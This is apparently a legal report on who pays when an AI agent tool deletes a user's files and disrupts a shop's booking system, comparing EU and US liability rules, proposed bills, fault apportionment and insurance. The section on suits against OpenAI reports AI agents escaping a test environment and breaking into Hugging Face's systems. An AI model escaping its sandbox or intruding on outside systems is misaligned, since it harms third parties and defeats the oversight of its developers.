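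The shop cannot recover its $40,000 under the directive. If it is a company, it has no claim because the directive compensates only natural persons. A sole trader is a natural person, but the directive does not cover professional data, such as the booking records, or purely financial loss, such as the lost sales. The shop can still sue under national law, which Article 6(3) does not affect. French law is fairly open to claims for purely financial loss, while German negligence law generally is not.

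The directive gives more protection to bystanders who suffer a private loss. If the agent had deleted photographs that the woman's neighbour kept in a shared folder, the neighbour could claim restoration costs from a liable supplier, even without having bought the service or seen the notice.

### Three suppliers of the same code

Suppose three suppliers release the same agent in January 2027, with the same MIT licence and expert-only notice, and the agent deletes someone's private files by mistake.

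Article 2(2) excludes from the directive a volunteer who posts the code on a public repository, charges nothing and collects no data, even if thousands of novices install the tool. The exclusion applies because the supply is non-commercial, whether or not the tool carries an expert-only notice. A user would have to claim under national negligence or contract law, where the licence and the notice may still matter.

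The second is a foundation with corporate sponsors. Under Recital 14, the starting assumption is that a non-profit's supply is not commercial, and sponsorship alone probably does not change that. A claimant would need to show more, such as that the foundation sells support at a profit, charges for a hosted version or exploits users' data. She could also argue that the free agent exists to sell the sponsors' AI models. That argument is weaker if the sponsors make those sales rather than the foundation, but stronger if the sponsors control the releases or if the setup steers users towards their paid services.

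The foundation might be an "open-source software steward" under the Cyber Resilience Act. This is an organisation, other than a manufacturer, that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial activities. Stewards need a cybersecurity policy and must cooperate with the authorities, but they have lighter duties than manufacturers and face no administrative fines under the Act. Manufacturers' reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 (European Commission, *Safer and more secure digital products*, 2026), but stewards' duties start in December 2027.

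A foundation would cite steward status as evidence that it does not supply software commercially. The argument is reasonable, but the product liability directive has no steward category, so a court would still have to examine how the foundation makes its money. An expert-only notice would not help the foundation show that its supply is non-commercial. OpenClaw's foundation would probably fall outside the directive if it is funded only by sponsorship and sells nothing, but no court has settled the point.

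The third is a paid hosting service, and recital 13 covers software that runs on a supplier's servers. Under recital 15, the service can be liable for defects in the free code as well as in its own. It cannot rely on the MIT licence's exclusion of liability or its own terms against the user, so it has to defend the design or argue that she was at fault for the loss. In most cases, she should sue this supplier.

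### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The shop would have gained more from the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022 and the EU later abandoned. The directive would have made claims based on fault easier to prove. It would have covered businesses as well as individuals, and any damage that national law compensates.

The proposal did not include strict liability, so claimants would still have had to prove that the defendant breached a duty of care and that the AI system's output, or its failure to produce one, caused the damage. If the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced what the AI system did, the court would have presumed a causal link between the two, which the defendant could have tried to disprove. For systems outside the high-risk category, this presumption would have applied only if the court found the link excessively difficult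 to prove. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems.

Because the woman was a private user, the presumption would have applied to her only if she had materially interfered with how the agent operated, or had failed to set its operating conditions when she was obliged and able to do so. It probably would not have applied to a novice who left every setting at its default. The shop would have had a better chance against the hosting company.

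In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it withdrew it later that year. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the withdrawal as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

The argument resumed in October 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, who heads the Commission's technology policy, repeatedly said at a summit in Dublin that month that the AI Act was enough to deal with autonomous agents. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, told Jahangir that several members of the European Parliament disagreed and thought the incidents had exposed gaps that left people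 and businesses not fully protected from large AI companies' harmful experiments.

The parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen split over the question in Parliament on 22 October. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted an act that also covered AI testing and development. She compared AI to a phone charger that explodes at home, for which everyone would hold the manufacturer liable. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

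Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member of the European Parliament who led its work on the package that amended the AI Act, opposed new rules. She argued that the Act already gave the EU a full rulebook, parts of which were not yet in force. Her side argues more broadly that Europe needs less regulation. A company might also reasonably object to another liability law before courts have applied the new product liability rules.

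Van Sparrentak's comparison understates the new product liability rules, which already treat a commercially supplied agent much like a charger if the agent injures someone or destroys their private property or data. Kokalari's reply has a different weakness, because the AI Act works mainly through duties, orders and fines and gives victims no general right to compensation. The main gaps in the product rules are business losses, purely financial losses and harm from systems that a company is still testing and has not yet supplied to anyone.

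A revived version of the 2022 proposal would make it easier for the shop to prove that the hosting company's carelessness caused the agent's mistake. But the shop could still lose if its national law does not compensate purely financial losses.

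## Check newer American statutes and bills on AI liability

Congress has not passed a law on who pays when an AI agent causes harm, so American claims still depend mostly on ordinary negligence and product law. California has added a rule that stops defendants from blaming the AI itself. Several bills would go much further, some by protecting developers and others by making them pay more often. Of these, the RISE Act comes closest to an expert-only rule, but it defines an expert far more strictly than any setup screen does.

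### California's ban on blaming the AI

Assembly Bill 316 added section 1714.46 to California's Civil Code, effective 1 January 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46*. The section applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant. These defendants may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*.

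Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* defines AI broadly. The definition covers a system that "varies in its level of autonomy" and works out from its input how to produce outputs that can affect physical or virtual environments. An agent tool connected to a model easily fits this definition. A developer who wrote only the software around the model seems to have a weak argument that the model alone is the AI, because the definition refers to a system, and the agent could not delete a file without that software.

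Suppose the invented case happened in California. The developer wrote the agent, the hosting company set it up and ran it, and the woman used it, so none of them could defend against the shop's claim by arguing that the agent disabled the booking system on its own. A website that only offered the code for download might fall outside the section, but it would have other defenses.

Section 1714.46 removes a defence but does not create a claim. The shop still has to prove negligence or some other wrong, and a loss of a kind that the law compensates. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill starts from the existing rule in section 1714(a) that people are responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care.

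Arguing that the AI acted autonomously may not have been a very promising defense. The independent act of another person can sometimes excuse a defendant, but software is not a person, and a Canadian tribunal had already rejected Air Canada's attempt to disown its chatbot. The bill's supporters also had chatbots in mind. In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell cited cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide, and called the bill "a simple but powerful guardrail". For someone suing over an agent tool, the main benefit may be avoiding the expense of litigating the agent's autonomy.

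#### What a defendant can still argue

Under the section, a defendant can still raise "any other affirmative defense", meaning a reason it should not have to pay even if the claimant's allegations are true. It can also present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". According to the California Legislature's digest of the bill, amendments of 2 September 2025 clarified the bill's effect on defences and evidence.

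An expert-only notice is therefore as useful to a developer as it was before. The developer can still use it against the woman's claim and argue in court that she caused most of the shop's loss. A developer has more reason to argue that the user is at fault if it can no longer blame the agent.

The AI is legally neither a person nor an entity, so a jury probably cannot assign it a share of the fault. California's rule could therefore shift some of the blame to the user or the victim, as a similar instruction did in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues.

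The hosting company is barred from arguing that it is not responsible because the agent caused the harm, but it can still argue that the harm was not foreseeable because nobody could have expected an agent with these settings to act that way. Courts may have trouble separating these arguments because both rely on the agent's unpredictable behavior. A court could ask what the company is using that behavior to prove. If the company uses it to show that a careful business would have taken the same precautions, it is making an ordinary negligence argument. Earlier complaints about the same kind of accident, or a notice that describes it, would be good evidence against that argument.

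### The suits against OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from one of its test environments and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. OpenAI was testing its own models, so no outside user had installed anything or clicked past a notice. One of the resulting lawsuits relies on section 1714.46.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest law group, filed that suit in San Francisco on 29 September. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST wants a court order against further intrusions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the complaint cites section 1714.46 to preempt the argument that the agents, not OpenAI, did the hacking. LASST says OpenAI is responsible because it "is both the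 developer and deployer of the AI". OpenAI has called the suit "completely without merit".

The section may help LASST less than it hopes, because it covers AI that allegedly harmed "the plaintiff", and the intrusion harmed Hugging Face. LASST's own injury is that its staff put aside dozens of hours of other work to brief officials and the public about the incident. OpenAI could argue that its agents did not cause that injury.

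LASST's claim also rests partly on California's computer crime law, which requires that the defendant acted "knowingly". OpenAI cannot use its agents' autonomy as a defence, but that does not prove that anyone at the company knew what the agents were doing. The complaint therefore alleges that employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness". The woman and the shop in the invented case would find it easier to rely on the section barring the autonomy defence, because the agent harmed them directly and they could sue for carelessness without proving knowledge.

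California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state accused the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). It is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance (Slashdot, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face, Other AI Model Loss of Control*, 2026). A public nuisance is conduct that interferes with the rights of the public at large. The state wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

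OpenAI responded that the state was singling it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified. That argument does not blame the agents, so section 1714.46 may never become central to the state's case. News coverage up to mid-November reported no ruling on the section in either suit.

### Four proposals compared

The table compares the California section with four proposals. The two federal bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its current term ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

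| Measure | Latest known status | Who is or would be liable | To whom | Effect of expertise or a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Civil Code section 1714.46 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Anyone already liable under other law, without the defence that the AI acted autonomously | Anyone with a claim under other law | Defendants can still rely on both where other law allows |
| RISE Act (federal) | In a Senate committee in June 2026 | The professional who used the AI, while a qualifying developer is immune | Mainly the professional's clients | The developer is immune only if the user is a "learned professional" |
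| AI LEAD Act (federal) | In a Senate committee in June 2026 | Developers, and deployers who substantially modify or intentionally misuse the AI | People harmed by the AI, with public prosecutors also able to sue | Contract terms that waive rights or unreasonably limit liability have no effect |
| Rhode Island Senate Bill 358 | Did not become law in the 2025 session | Developers of AI models | People who were not using the AI | What the user could foresee matters |
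| SAFE AI Act (federal) | Discussion draft in December 2026 | Developers of AI models | Third parties | A notice to the user would not amount to a third party's consent |

### The RISE Act as an expert-only rule

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act on 12 June 2025. U.S. Congress' *S. 2081* (2025) gives its purpose as establishing "immunity from civil liability for certain artificial intelligence developers". According to PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025*, a developer would be immune from liability for its AI's errors when licensed "learned professionals" use the AI to provide professional services. AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* listed no co-sponsors in April 2026, and the bill was still with the Senate Commerce Committee in June.

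Like an expert-only notice, the bill separates experts from everyone else and makes the experts bear more of the risk. But a developer could not get the protection just by saying who should use its product. According to LegisTrack's *RISE Act of 2025*, the developer would have to publish a model card, which describes a model and its tested abilities, and a model specification, which sets out how the model should behave, before releasing the AI. It could black out parts of the specification only to protect trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each omission in writing. It would also have to give professionals clear documentation.

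The RISE Act resembles the rule for prescription drugs, under which a manufacturer usually has to warn only the doctor. The drug rule limits only claims about warnings, but the bill would protect a qualifying developer from liability for the AI's errors more generally, so a client probably could not sue over a poor design either. As introduced, the bill would not protect a developer that acted recklessly or deliberately.

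#### The case for the bill

Senator Cynthia Lummis argues that professionals should remain responsible for their own work. *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), from her office, gives doctors, lawyers, engineers and financial advisers as examples. They would keep their duty to check what the AI produces and "stand behind the advice they deliver". Lummis denies that the bill gives blanket immunity and says it "creates predictable standards that encourage safer AI development".

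The bill divides the work sensibly between doctors and developers. A doctor can examine the patient, compare the AI's suggestion with other evidence and reject it. The company that built the AI can't do this, but it knows how it tested the AI and where the AI tends to fail, so the bill requires it to share that knowledge in return for protection. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* explains that the bill keeps the ordinary malpractice standards for professionals, so a harmed patient would still have someone to sue.

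Lummis also presents the bill as a way to get AI companies to be more open, writing on X that "we can't let labs write the rules in the shadows". Even people who dislike immunity might accept it in exchange for disclosure, since a published list of failures would help every user. The weakness is that a developer could decline the immunity, keep its documents private and accept the ordinary risk of being sued.

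A more serious objection is that immunity would weaken the developer's reason to look for faults that no single professional can see. If an AI gives a slightly wrong drug dose in one case out of 10,000, each doctor may never notice, while the developer could find the pattern in its records. The bill's disclosure conditions reduce this problem but don't remove it, because a developer can't disclose faults it hasn't found.

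#### Why the bill does not fit a mass-market agent

The RISE Act would not protect the developer in the invented case. The woman was tidying her own files and has no professional licence, and clicking past an expert-only notice would not make her a learned professional.

The bill would also exclude most of the people OpenClaw's notice was meant for, because American programmers generally need no licence. The national body that sets engineering licence exams dropped its software exam in 2019 because so few people took it. A security specialist with 20 years of experience might satisfy OpenClaw's notice and still not qualify under the bill. A newly licensed lawyer who has never used a terminal would qualify when using an agent for a client, but not when using it for personal tasks.

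Lummis's reasoning is also harder to apply to agents, because it assumes that the AI produces something for a professional to verify, such as a diagnosis or a draft contract. An agent that runs commands without approval may delete the client's documents before the lawyer sees anything. The lawyer may deserve the blame for choosing those settings, but the argument that a professional stood between the AI and the client is much weaker, which also weakens the case for protecting the developer.

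The developer of an agent tool might also be unable to meet the conditions. OpenClaw's developers did not train the models it runs on, and users can connect different ones. Only the model provider can write a full model card, because the tool's developer never saw the model's testing. The developer would also need to know which users hold licences, which is hardly possible when anyone can download the code anonymously.

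The bill would be a much better fit for an agent sold to law firms by a company that checks each customer's licence, supplies the required documents and has the agent show its work before acting. The developer of a free public tool has none of those controls, and writing "experts only" on the setup screen would not add them.

### The AI LEAD Act and contractual waivers

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, took almost the opposite approach in a bill they introduced on 29 September 2025. According to PolicySoup's summary, *AI LEAD Act*, the bill treats AI systems as products and makes developers liable for defective design, inadequate warnings, broken express promises and unreasonably dangerous products. That would settle the dispute over whether AI software is a product. In June 2026 the bill was still with the Senate Judiciary Committee.

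Section 201 of U.S. Congress' *AI LEAD Act*, headed "Unconscionable liability limitations", is the part that matters most for disclaimers. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* explains that the section covers contracts between developers and deployers, and contracts that either makes with consumers. A term in such a contract would be unenforceable if it waived a right or "unreasonably" limited liability for harm by an AI system, whether the liability arose under the bill or state law.

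This goes beyond the American rule on disclaimers for products, which protects people only against physical harm. The hosting company probably could not use a $100 cap against the woman's $8,000 claim. But because of the word "unreasonably", a large business that accepted a lower limit in return for a lower price might still be held to it.

If the developer argues that the MIT licence is a contract and that the woman therefore agreed to its liability exclusion, section 201 applies and probably makes the exclusion unenforceable. If the developer argues that the licence is only a permission, section 201 may not apply, but then the woman never agreed to give up anything.

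An expert-only notice would remain valid because it does not waive a right or limit liability. The developer could use it as a warning, or as evidence of how people were supposed to use the tool. The second use could be valuable because, according to the committee's summary, a deployer counts as a developer if it substantially modifies an AI system or intentionally misuses it "contrary to its intended use". A hosting company that knows about the notice and still sells the tool to beginners is arguably misusing it in this way. The notice would then help shift liability to the hosting company, which has more money than the woman and knew more than she did.

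The same argument works less well against the woman. Section 201 distinguishes consumers from deployers, and she looks like a consumer. Asking the agent to organise her files was also not intentional misuse. The developer's design would remain open to challenge in any case, and its later announcements might contradict the notice's description of the intended use.

According to *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, a summary by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, the hosting company, as a deployer, can ask the court to dismiss it from the case if the developer is available and solvent. A volunteer who gives code away may well be neither, so companies that build a business on free agents could often end up as the main defendants.

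The bill's effect on the shop is less certain. The headings of its liability sections mention harm to a "business or consumer", and the bill as introduced counts financial injury as harm, which would help a claim for lost sales. But Barnes & Thornburg say that those who could sue are individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General, so a sole trader might have a better chance than a company.

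Claimants would have four years to sue, and the law would apply to any suit filed after it took effect, even for earlier harm. An agent's mistake in 2026 could therefore lead to a claim under a statute passed later. Barnes & Thornburg consider that potentially unfair, and a developer who chose a free licence partly for its liability exclusion would surely agree. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, Linda Lipsen, who heads a trial lawyers' association and supports the bill, says that victims should be able to go before a judge and jury "just as they can with any other product". Her members would gain business from the bill, but the comparison is fair for a tool that installs and runs like any other consumer software.

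### Proposals for people who never used the AI

Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358 of 2025 would have made the developer of an AI model strictly liable to people who were not using the model. The rule was meant to cover conduct that would be a legal wrong if a human did it, and that neither the user nor an intermediary who adapted the model intended or could reasonably have anticipated. In this report's terms, the liable company would normally be the model provider, not the developer of the agent tool.

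Under that bill, the more clearly an expert-only notice told users what might go wrong, the more easily the model provider could have argued that the harm was foreseeable to the user or the tool's developer. If courts considered what the particular user could foresee, the provider would also have been more exposed to liability for accidents by novices than by experts, who can anticipate more.

The shop might not have recovered its $40,000. Strict liability does not by itself change which losses can be recovered, so if a human who carelessly filled a booking system with false appointments would owe nothing for the lost sales, the model provider would probably owe nothing either.

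A similar idea has since reached Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy (a Republican). Most of the draft concerns government oversight of advanced models, including evaluators inside AI companies, but it would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would not override stronger state laws, so California's section 1714.46 could still apply alongside it.

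The draft is at the earliest stage, and most of its measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became law. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has proposed the CLAIM Act, which has the same aim. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported on 7 October that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

Starting with third parties makes sense because the shop, unlike the woman, had no say in whether the agent ran. The model provider can also do more than the shop to stop a model from interfering with other people's systems. But the provider may not know that someone has connected its model to an agent with full access to a computer. The tool's developer, the hosting company and perhaps the user chose that access.

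If such a rule passed, model providers would have to pay for some accidents by novices, even though they hadn't written the notice or chosen the default settings. This would give them a financial interest in who runs agent tools. Their obvious response would be to add conditions to the contracts under which tools connect to their models, such as a requirement that an agent get approval before changing anything on a stranger's system.

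## Divide the loss among developer, distributor and user

When several parties carelessly contribute to the same accident, a court has to decide how much each pays. Suppose that the shop and the woman in the invented case have won every earlier argument, including that the law compensates their kind of loss and that neither the licence nor the hosting company's terms block the woman's claim. A jury then assigns 25 percent of the fault to the developer, 35 percent to the hosting company, 40 percent to the woman and none to the shop.

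On those figures, the developer's share of the shop's $40,000 loss is $10,000, the hosting company's is $14,000 and the woman's is $16,000. Another jury could easily choose other percentages. The American Law Institute's Restatement on apportionment directs juries to consider how each party's conduct created the risk, how much that party knew about the risk and how closely the conduct is connected to the harm, but there is no formula for converting those factors into percentages. Forty percent is a large share for someone who changed no settings, so this jury must have given the notice considerable weight.

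### When the claimant is also at fault

The woman is also claiming the $8,000 she spent restoring her files. Most American states apply comparative fault, which reduces a claimant's compensation by their share of the blame. With 40 percent of the blame, she receives $4,800.

If her share rises, the result depends on the state. Under the pure form of the rule, she recovers something however high her share is. About ten states, including California, generally use this form, according to Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Contributory Negligence/Comparative Fault Laws in All 50 States* (2018), a law firm's chart last updated in June 2026. Most of the others use a modified form, which bars recovery at 50 percent or more in ten states and only above 50 percent in about two dozen. Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia keep the older rule of contributory negligence,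 under which even 1 percent of the fault normally defeats the claim.

| Woman's share of fault | Pure rule | Cut-off at 50 percent | Cut-off above 50 percent | Contributory negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $4,800 | $4,800 | $4,800 | $0 |
| 50% | $4,000 | $0 | $4,000 | $0 |
| 60% | $3,200 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The date of the loss can matter as much as the place. Louisiana replaced the pure rule with the modified one for accidents on or after 1 January 2026. If the woman lived there and was 60 percent at fault, she would recover $3,200 for files lost on 31 December 2025 but nothing for files lost a day later.

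Some states with modified comparative fault, including Minnesota, also compare the claimant's share of fault with each defendant's separately. In Minnesota the woman would recover nothing even at 40 percent fault, because her share is larger than both the developer's 25 percent and the hosting company's 35 percent. Hawaii adds the defendants' shares together, so she would keep her $4,800. Michigan's cut-off blocks only compensation for non-economic harm such as distress, so she could still recover part of the restoration cost if she were 60 percent at fault.

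In *Li v. Yellow Cab* (1975), the Supreme Court of California chose the pure rule over a cut-off. The main argument for a cut-off was the moral one that a person who is more to blame should not collect from someone who is less to blame. The court objected that under a cut-off, a claimant with 49 percent of the fault recovers 51 percent of the damages while a claimant with 50 percent recovers nothing. It also noted that Wisconsin's cut-off had led to many appeals over whether the two sides were equally negligent. The moral argument is stronger if the woman is suing an unpaid programmer than if she is suing the company that took her money and chose her settings.

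Some states apply these rules to negligence claims but not to product liability claims, so the woman's lawyer should check which rule applies to each claim.

### Paying a share or answering for the whole

The shop's main worry is that the woman has no money. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share, so the shop loses whatever share a defendant can't pay. Under joint and several liability, the shop can collect the full $40,000 from any one defendant, who must then recover the others' shares through a claim called contribution.

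| Who is able to pay | Shop receives under separate shares | Shop receives if each answers for the whole |
|---|---|---|
| All three | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Developer and hosting company | $24,000 | $40,000 |
| Hosting company only | $14,000 | $40,000 |

Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Joint and Several Liability and Contribution Laws in All 50 States* (2018, updated June 2026) counts 14 states where each defendant is liable only for its own share of the damages, 7 where each is liable for the full amount, and 29 that mix the two rules. In many of the mixed states, a defendant is liable for the full amount only if its share of the fault is above a set percentage.

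California divides the loss by type instead. Until 1986, any careless defendant there could have to pay the others' shares as well as its own, according to the Supreme Court of California in *DaFonte v. Up-Right* (1992). Voters then limited each defendant to its own share of non-economic harm. California's *Civil Code section 1431.2* counts "loss of business or employment opportunities" as economic, so the shop could still collect all $40,000 from the hosting company. In Texas, a defendant less than 51 percent at fault does not have to pay the whole loss, according to *Joint and Several Liability*, a page from ATRA, a group that campaigns for limits on lawsuits. None of the three is that much at fault here, so the shop would get $24,000.

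If the developer and the hosting company have to cover the woman's $16,000 share, they may still argue over how to split it. Connecticut allows a court to divide an uncollectable share among the other defendants in proportion to their own shares. The developer would then pay about $6,667 more, for a total of $16,667, and the hosting company about $9,333 more, for a total of $23,333. Alabama generally allows no contribution between careless defendants, so a hosting company that paid the full amount there would have no claim on the developer unless the two had agreed to contribution.

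A company that was 35 percent to blame will object to paying 100 percent of the loss. The objection is reasonable when the claimant was also careless. It is weaker when the claimant is the shop, because the shop would otherwise bear most of the loss despite being the only party that did not help cause it.

### What an ignored notice does to the percentages

An expert-only notice that the woman clicked past gives the developer and the hosting company a reason to argue that she should bear a larger share of the fault. If the jury assigns 15 percent to the developer, 25 percent to the hosting company and 60 percent to her, her own claim falls to $3,200 or disappears. If she also cannot pay the shop, and the state makes each party pay only its own share, the shop receives $16,000 instead of $24,000, even though it never saw the notice.

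In states with fault thresholds, a small change in a defendant's share of the fault can matter. In Illinois, a defendant with at least 25 percent of the fault is generally liable for an entire property loss, while one with less pays only its share. A developer at exactly 25 percent could have to pay the shop the full $40,000. If the jury assigns it 24 percent because of the notice, the developer owes $9,600.

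The experts-only notice does not exclude the developer and distributor from the division of the loss. In *Li*, the court also merged one form of assumption of risk into comparative fault, so California claimants who unreasonably take a known risk now bear a larger share of the fault. Yao would also count an informed choice against the user, but thinks that a single permission prompt at setup does little once an agent has been acting for some time. By that standard, the woman's click on an experts-only screen should count against her much less than switching off a prompt that said the agent might delete her files.

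The hosting company also ignored the notice. It sold the tool to beginners after it read, or should have read, that the tool was unsuitable for them. A jury could assign 15 percent of the responsibility to the developer, 50 percent to the company and 35 percent to the woman. She would then recover $5,200 for her files, and the company's share of the shop's loss would be $20,000. In this version, the notice reduces the developer's share mostly by increasing the company's.

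The jury's choice between the versions may depend on the evidence, and the hosting company controls the logs of what the woman asked for and what the agent did. Yao suggests that courts could hold missing or self-serving logs against the party that controlled them, which would give a host good reason to keep complete ones.

### Who could have prevented the loss most cheaply

Fault percentages depend on who behaved badly. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi took a different approach in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued that accident law should keep down the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them, and that one way to do this is to place the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. In a 1972 article with Jon Hirschoff, he turned this into a test for strict liability. The court asks which party was in the best position to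 compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on that comparison. The court does not need to decide whether a precaution was worth taking.

Suppose a hosting company has 1,000 customers, and once a year one customer's agent does $40,000 of damage to an outsider's system. If every customer spent two hours learning which actions to block, the risk would fall to almost nothing. At $25 an hour, that would cost $50,000, more than the damage itself. The company could get the same result with a check that costs $15,000 a year to build and maintain.

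If customers bear the loss, each pays an average of $40 a year, but avoiding it would cost $50, so even well-informed customers would leave the settings alone. If the company bears the loss, it spends $15,000 to save $40,000. In theory, customers could each offer the company $15 to prevent the loss, but few know the risk exists. The shops that might be hurt don't know whom to bargain with.

The developer could build the check into the tool itself. If that cost $25,000 a year, the hosting company would be the cheaper avoider as long as it was the only distributor. If two distributors each spent $15,000 on their own version, it would be cheaper for the developer to do the work once. The developer's advantage grows as more companies distribute the tool, though anyone who modifies the code can remove the check.

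The woman could have prevented the loss of her own files much more easily than the harm to the shop. She knew which files mattered and could have copied them to an external drive for well under $100. She knew nothing about the shop's booking system and had no practical way to protect it short of not running the agent. A court that followed Calabresi might leave her with much of the $8,000 and very little of the $40,000. Juries can reach a similar result by setting different percentages for the two claims.

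The shop could have kept a copy of its bookings, as many businesses should. But it had never heard of the tool it would have been protecting itself against, and thousands of other shops would have had to take the same precaution. The hosting company is the strongest candidate to bear most of both losses, because it knew its customers were beginners, chose their settings and could have kept backups for all of them.

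This reasoning requires cost figures that perhaps nobody has, and it can place a loss on a party that was not at fault. It also works badly when the cheapest way to prevent a loss requires two parties to act together, for instance if the developer has to build a safeguard and the host has to switch it on.

### The case for sparing volunteers

If the developer is one programmer who wrote the tool in their spare time and gave it away, there are good reasons not to make them pay $10,000.

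The developer gave the code away, and people usually expect less of a gift than of a purchase. German law reflects this view by imposing lighter liability for gifts. A seller can also raise the price to cover future claims, but a volunteer earns nothing from the code, even though each download adds to the exposure.

The strongest argument against making developers bear part of the loss is that volunteers might stop publishing their code. They keep very little of the value it creates for others, so even a modest risk of being sued could outweigh what they get from sharing it. In 2023 the Python Software Foundation, which looks after the Python programming language, warned that the EU's draft Cyber Resilience Act could make it financially liable for products that contained Python code and had earned it nothing. The EU later narrowed the law, and its product liability rules also exclude non-commercial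 open-source software. It is hard to know how many programmers would stop publishing if they faced liability, because disclaimers have protected them from it.

The US federal Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 generally shields unpaid volunteers of non-profit organisations from liability for ordinary negligence in their volunteer work, but not for gross negligence or recklessness, and it does not shield the organisation. If the OpenClaw Foundation qualifies as a non-profit under the Act, an unpaid contributor could be protected while the foundation could still be held liable. Steinberger would not have had this protection in November 2025, when he was publishing on his own.

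The shop can reply that nobody gave it anything. The gift went to the woman and the hosting company, and generosity towards one person is a poor reason to make another bear the damage. American courts once gave charities broad immunity, partly to protect donated money, but most abandoned it during the twentieth century as liability insurance became common. That history supports holding a well-funded foundation to ordinary standards, but it gives less support for doing the same to an uninsured individual.

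The other reply is that the victim can still be compensated if the law exempts the volunteer developer but holds a commercial distributor liable. The hosting company has revenue, knows its customers and can buy insurance. If the law excused the developer and let the shop collect the full $40,000 from the company, the shop would lose nothing. If the state instead made each party liable only for its own share and still assigned 25 percent to the developer, the shop would lose $10,000. An exemption for volunteers therefore works best alongside a rule that makes commercial distributors liable for the code they sell.

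That solution fails when there is no distributor. If a novice installs the tool directly from the code repository, she may be the only defendant besides the developer, and she may be unable to pay damages. Limiting volunteer developers' liability to gross negligence is a reasonable compromise. It would protect a developer who made an ordinary mistake, but not one who kept receiving reports of destroyed files and ignored an easy fix.

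### What insurers cover and exclude

The argument for placing losses on companies assumes that companies can insure against those losses. For years, general business policies covered AI accidents by default because they didn't mention AI, which is known as "silent AI" coverage. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes how insurers are ending this coverage. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

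The broadest ISO form removes general liability cover for injury and property damage "arising out of" generative AI. A separate form does the same for policies that cover a company's products, according to Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. The definition of generative AI covers any machine-based system trained on data that can create content, including code, so it almost certainly includes an agent running on a language model. One insurer has a broader exclusion, for any actual or alleged use of AI "by any person or entity".

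It is unclear how widely insurers have adopted these exclusions. The founder of Testudo, a start-up that sells AI cover, predicted that 95 percent of insurers would use them immediately, but he had an interest in saying so. PYMNTS's *Insurers Face a New Risk From Autonomous Robots* reports that Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI-related damage. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a vice president at ISO's parent company, who had helped write the forms, did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

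If the hosting company's policy has the exclusion, the company and its insurer would probably dispute the meaning of "arising out of". The insurer would say that an AI agent disabled the booking system, and the company would say that the loss arose from its own poor choice of settings. Courts often read the phrase broadly, but they also tend to read exclusions in the policyholder's favour. Even without the exclusion, standard general liability policies are not a reliable source of payment for lost files, because they cover damage to tangible property and define it to exclude electronic data.

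Technology errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers claims over faulty software and services, suits the hosting company better. The law firm Fenwick notes that these policies could cover liability for software errors or failures, though insurers are now redefining their AI coverage.

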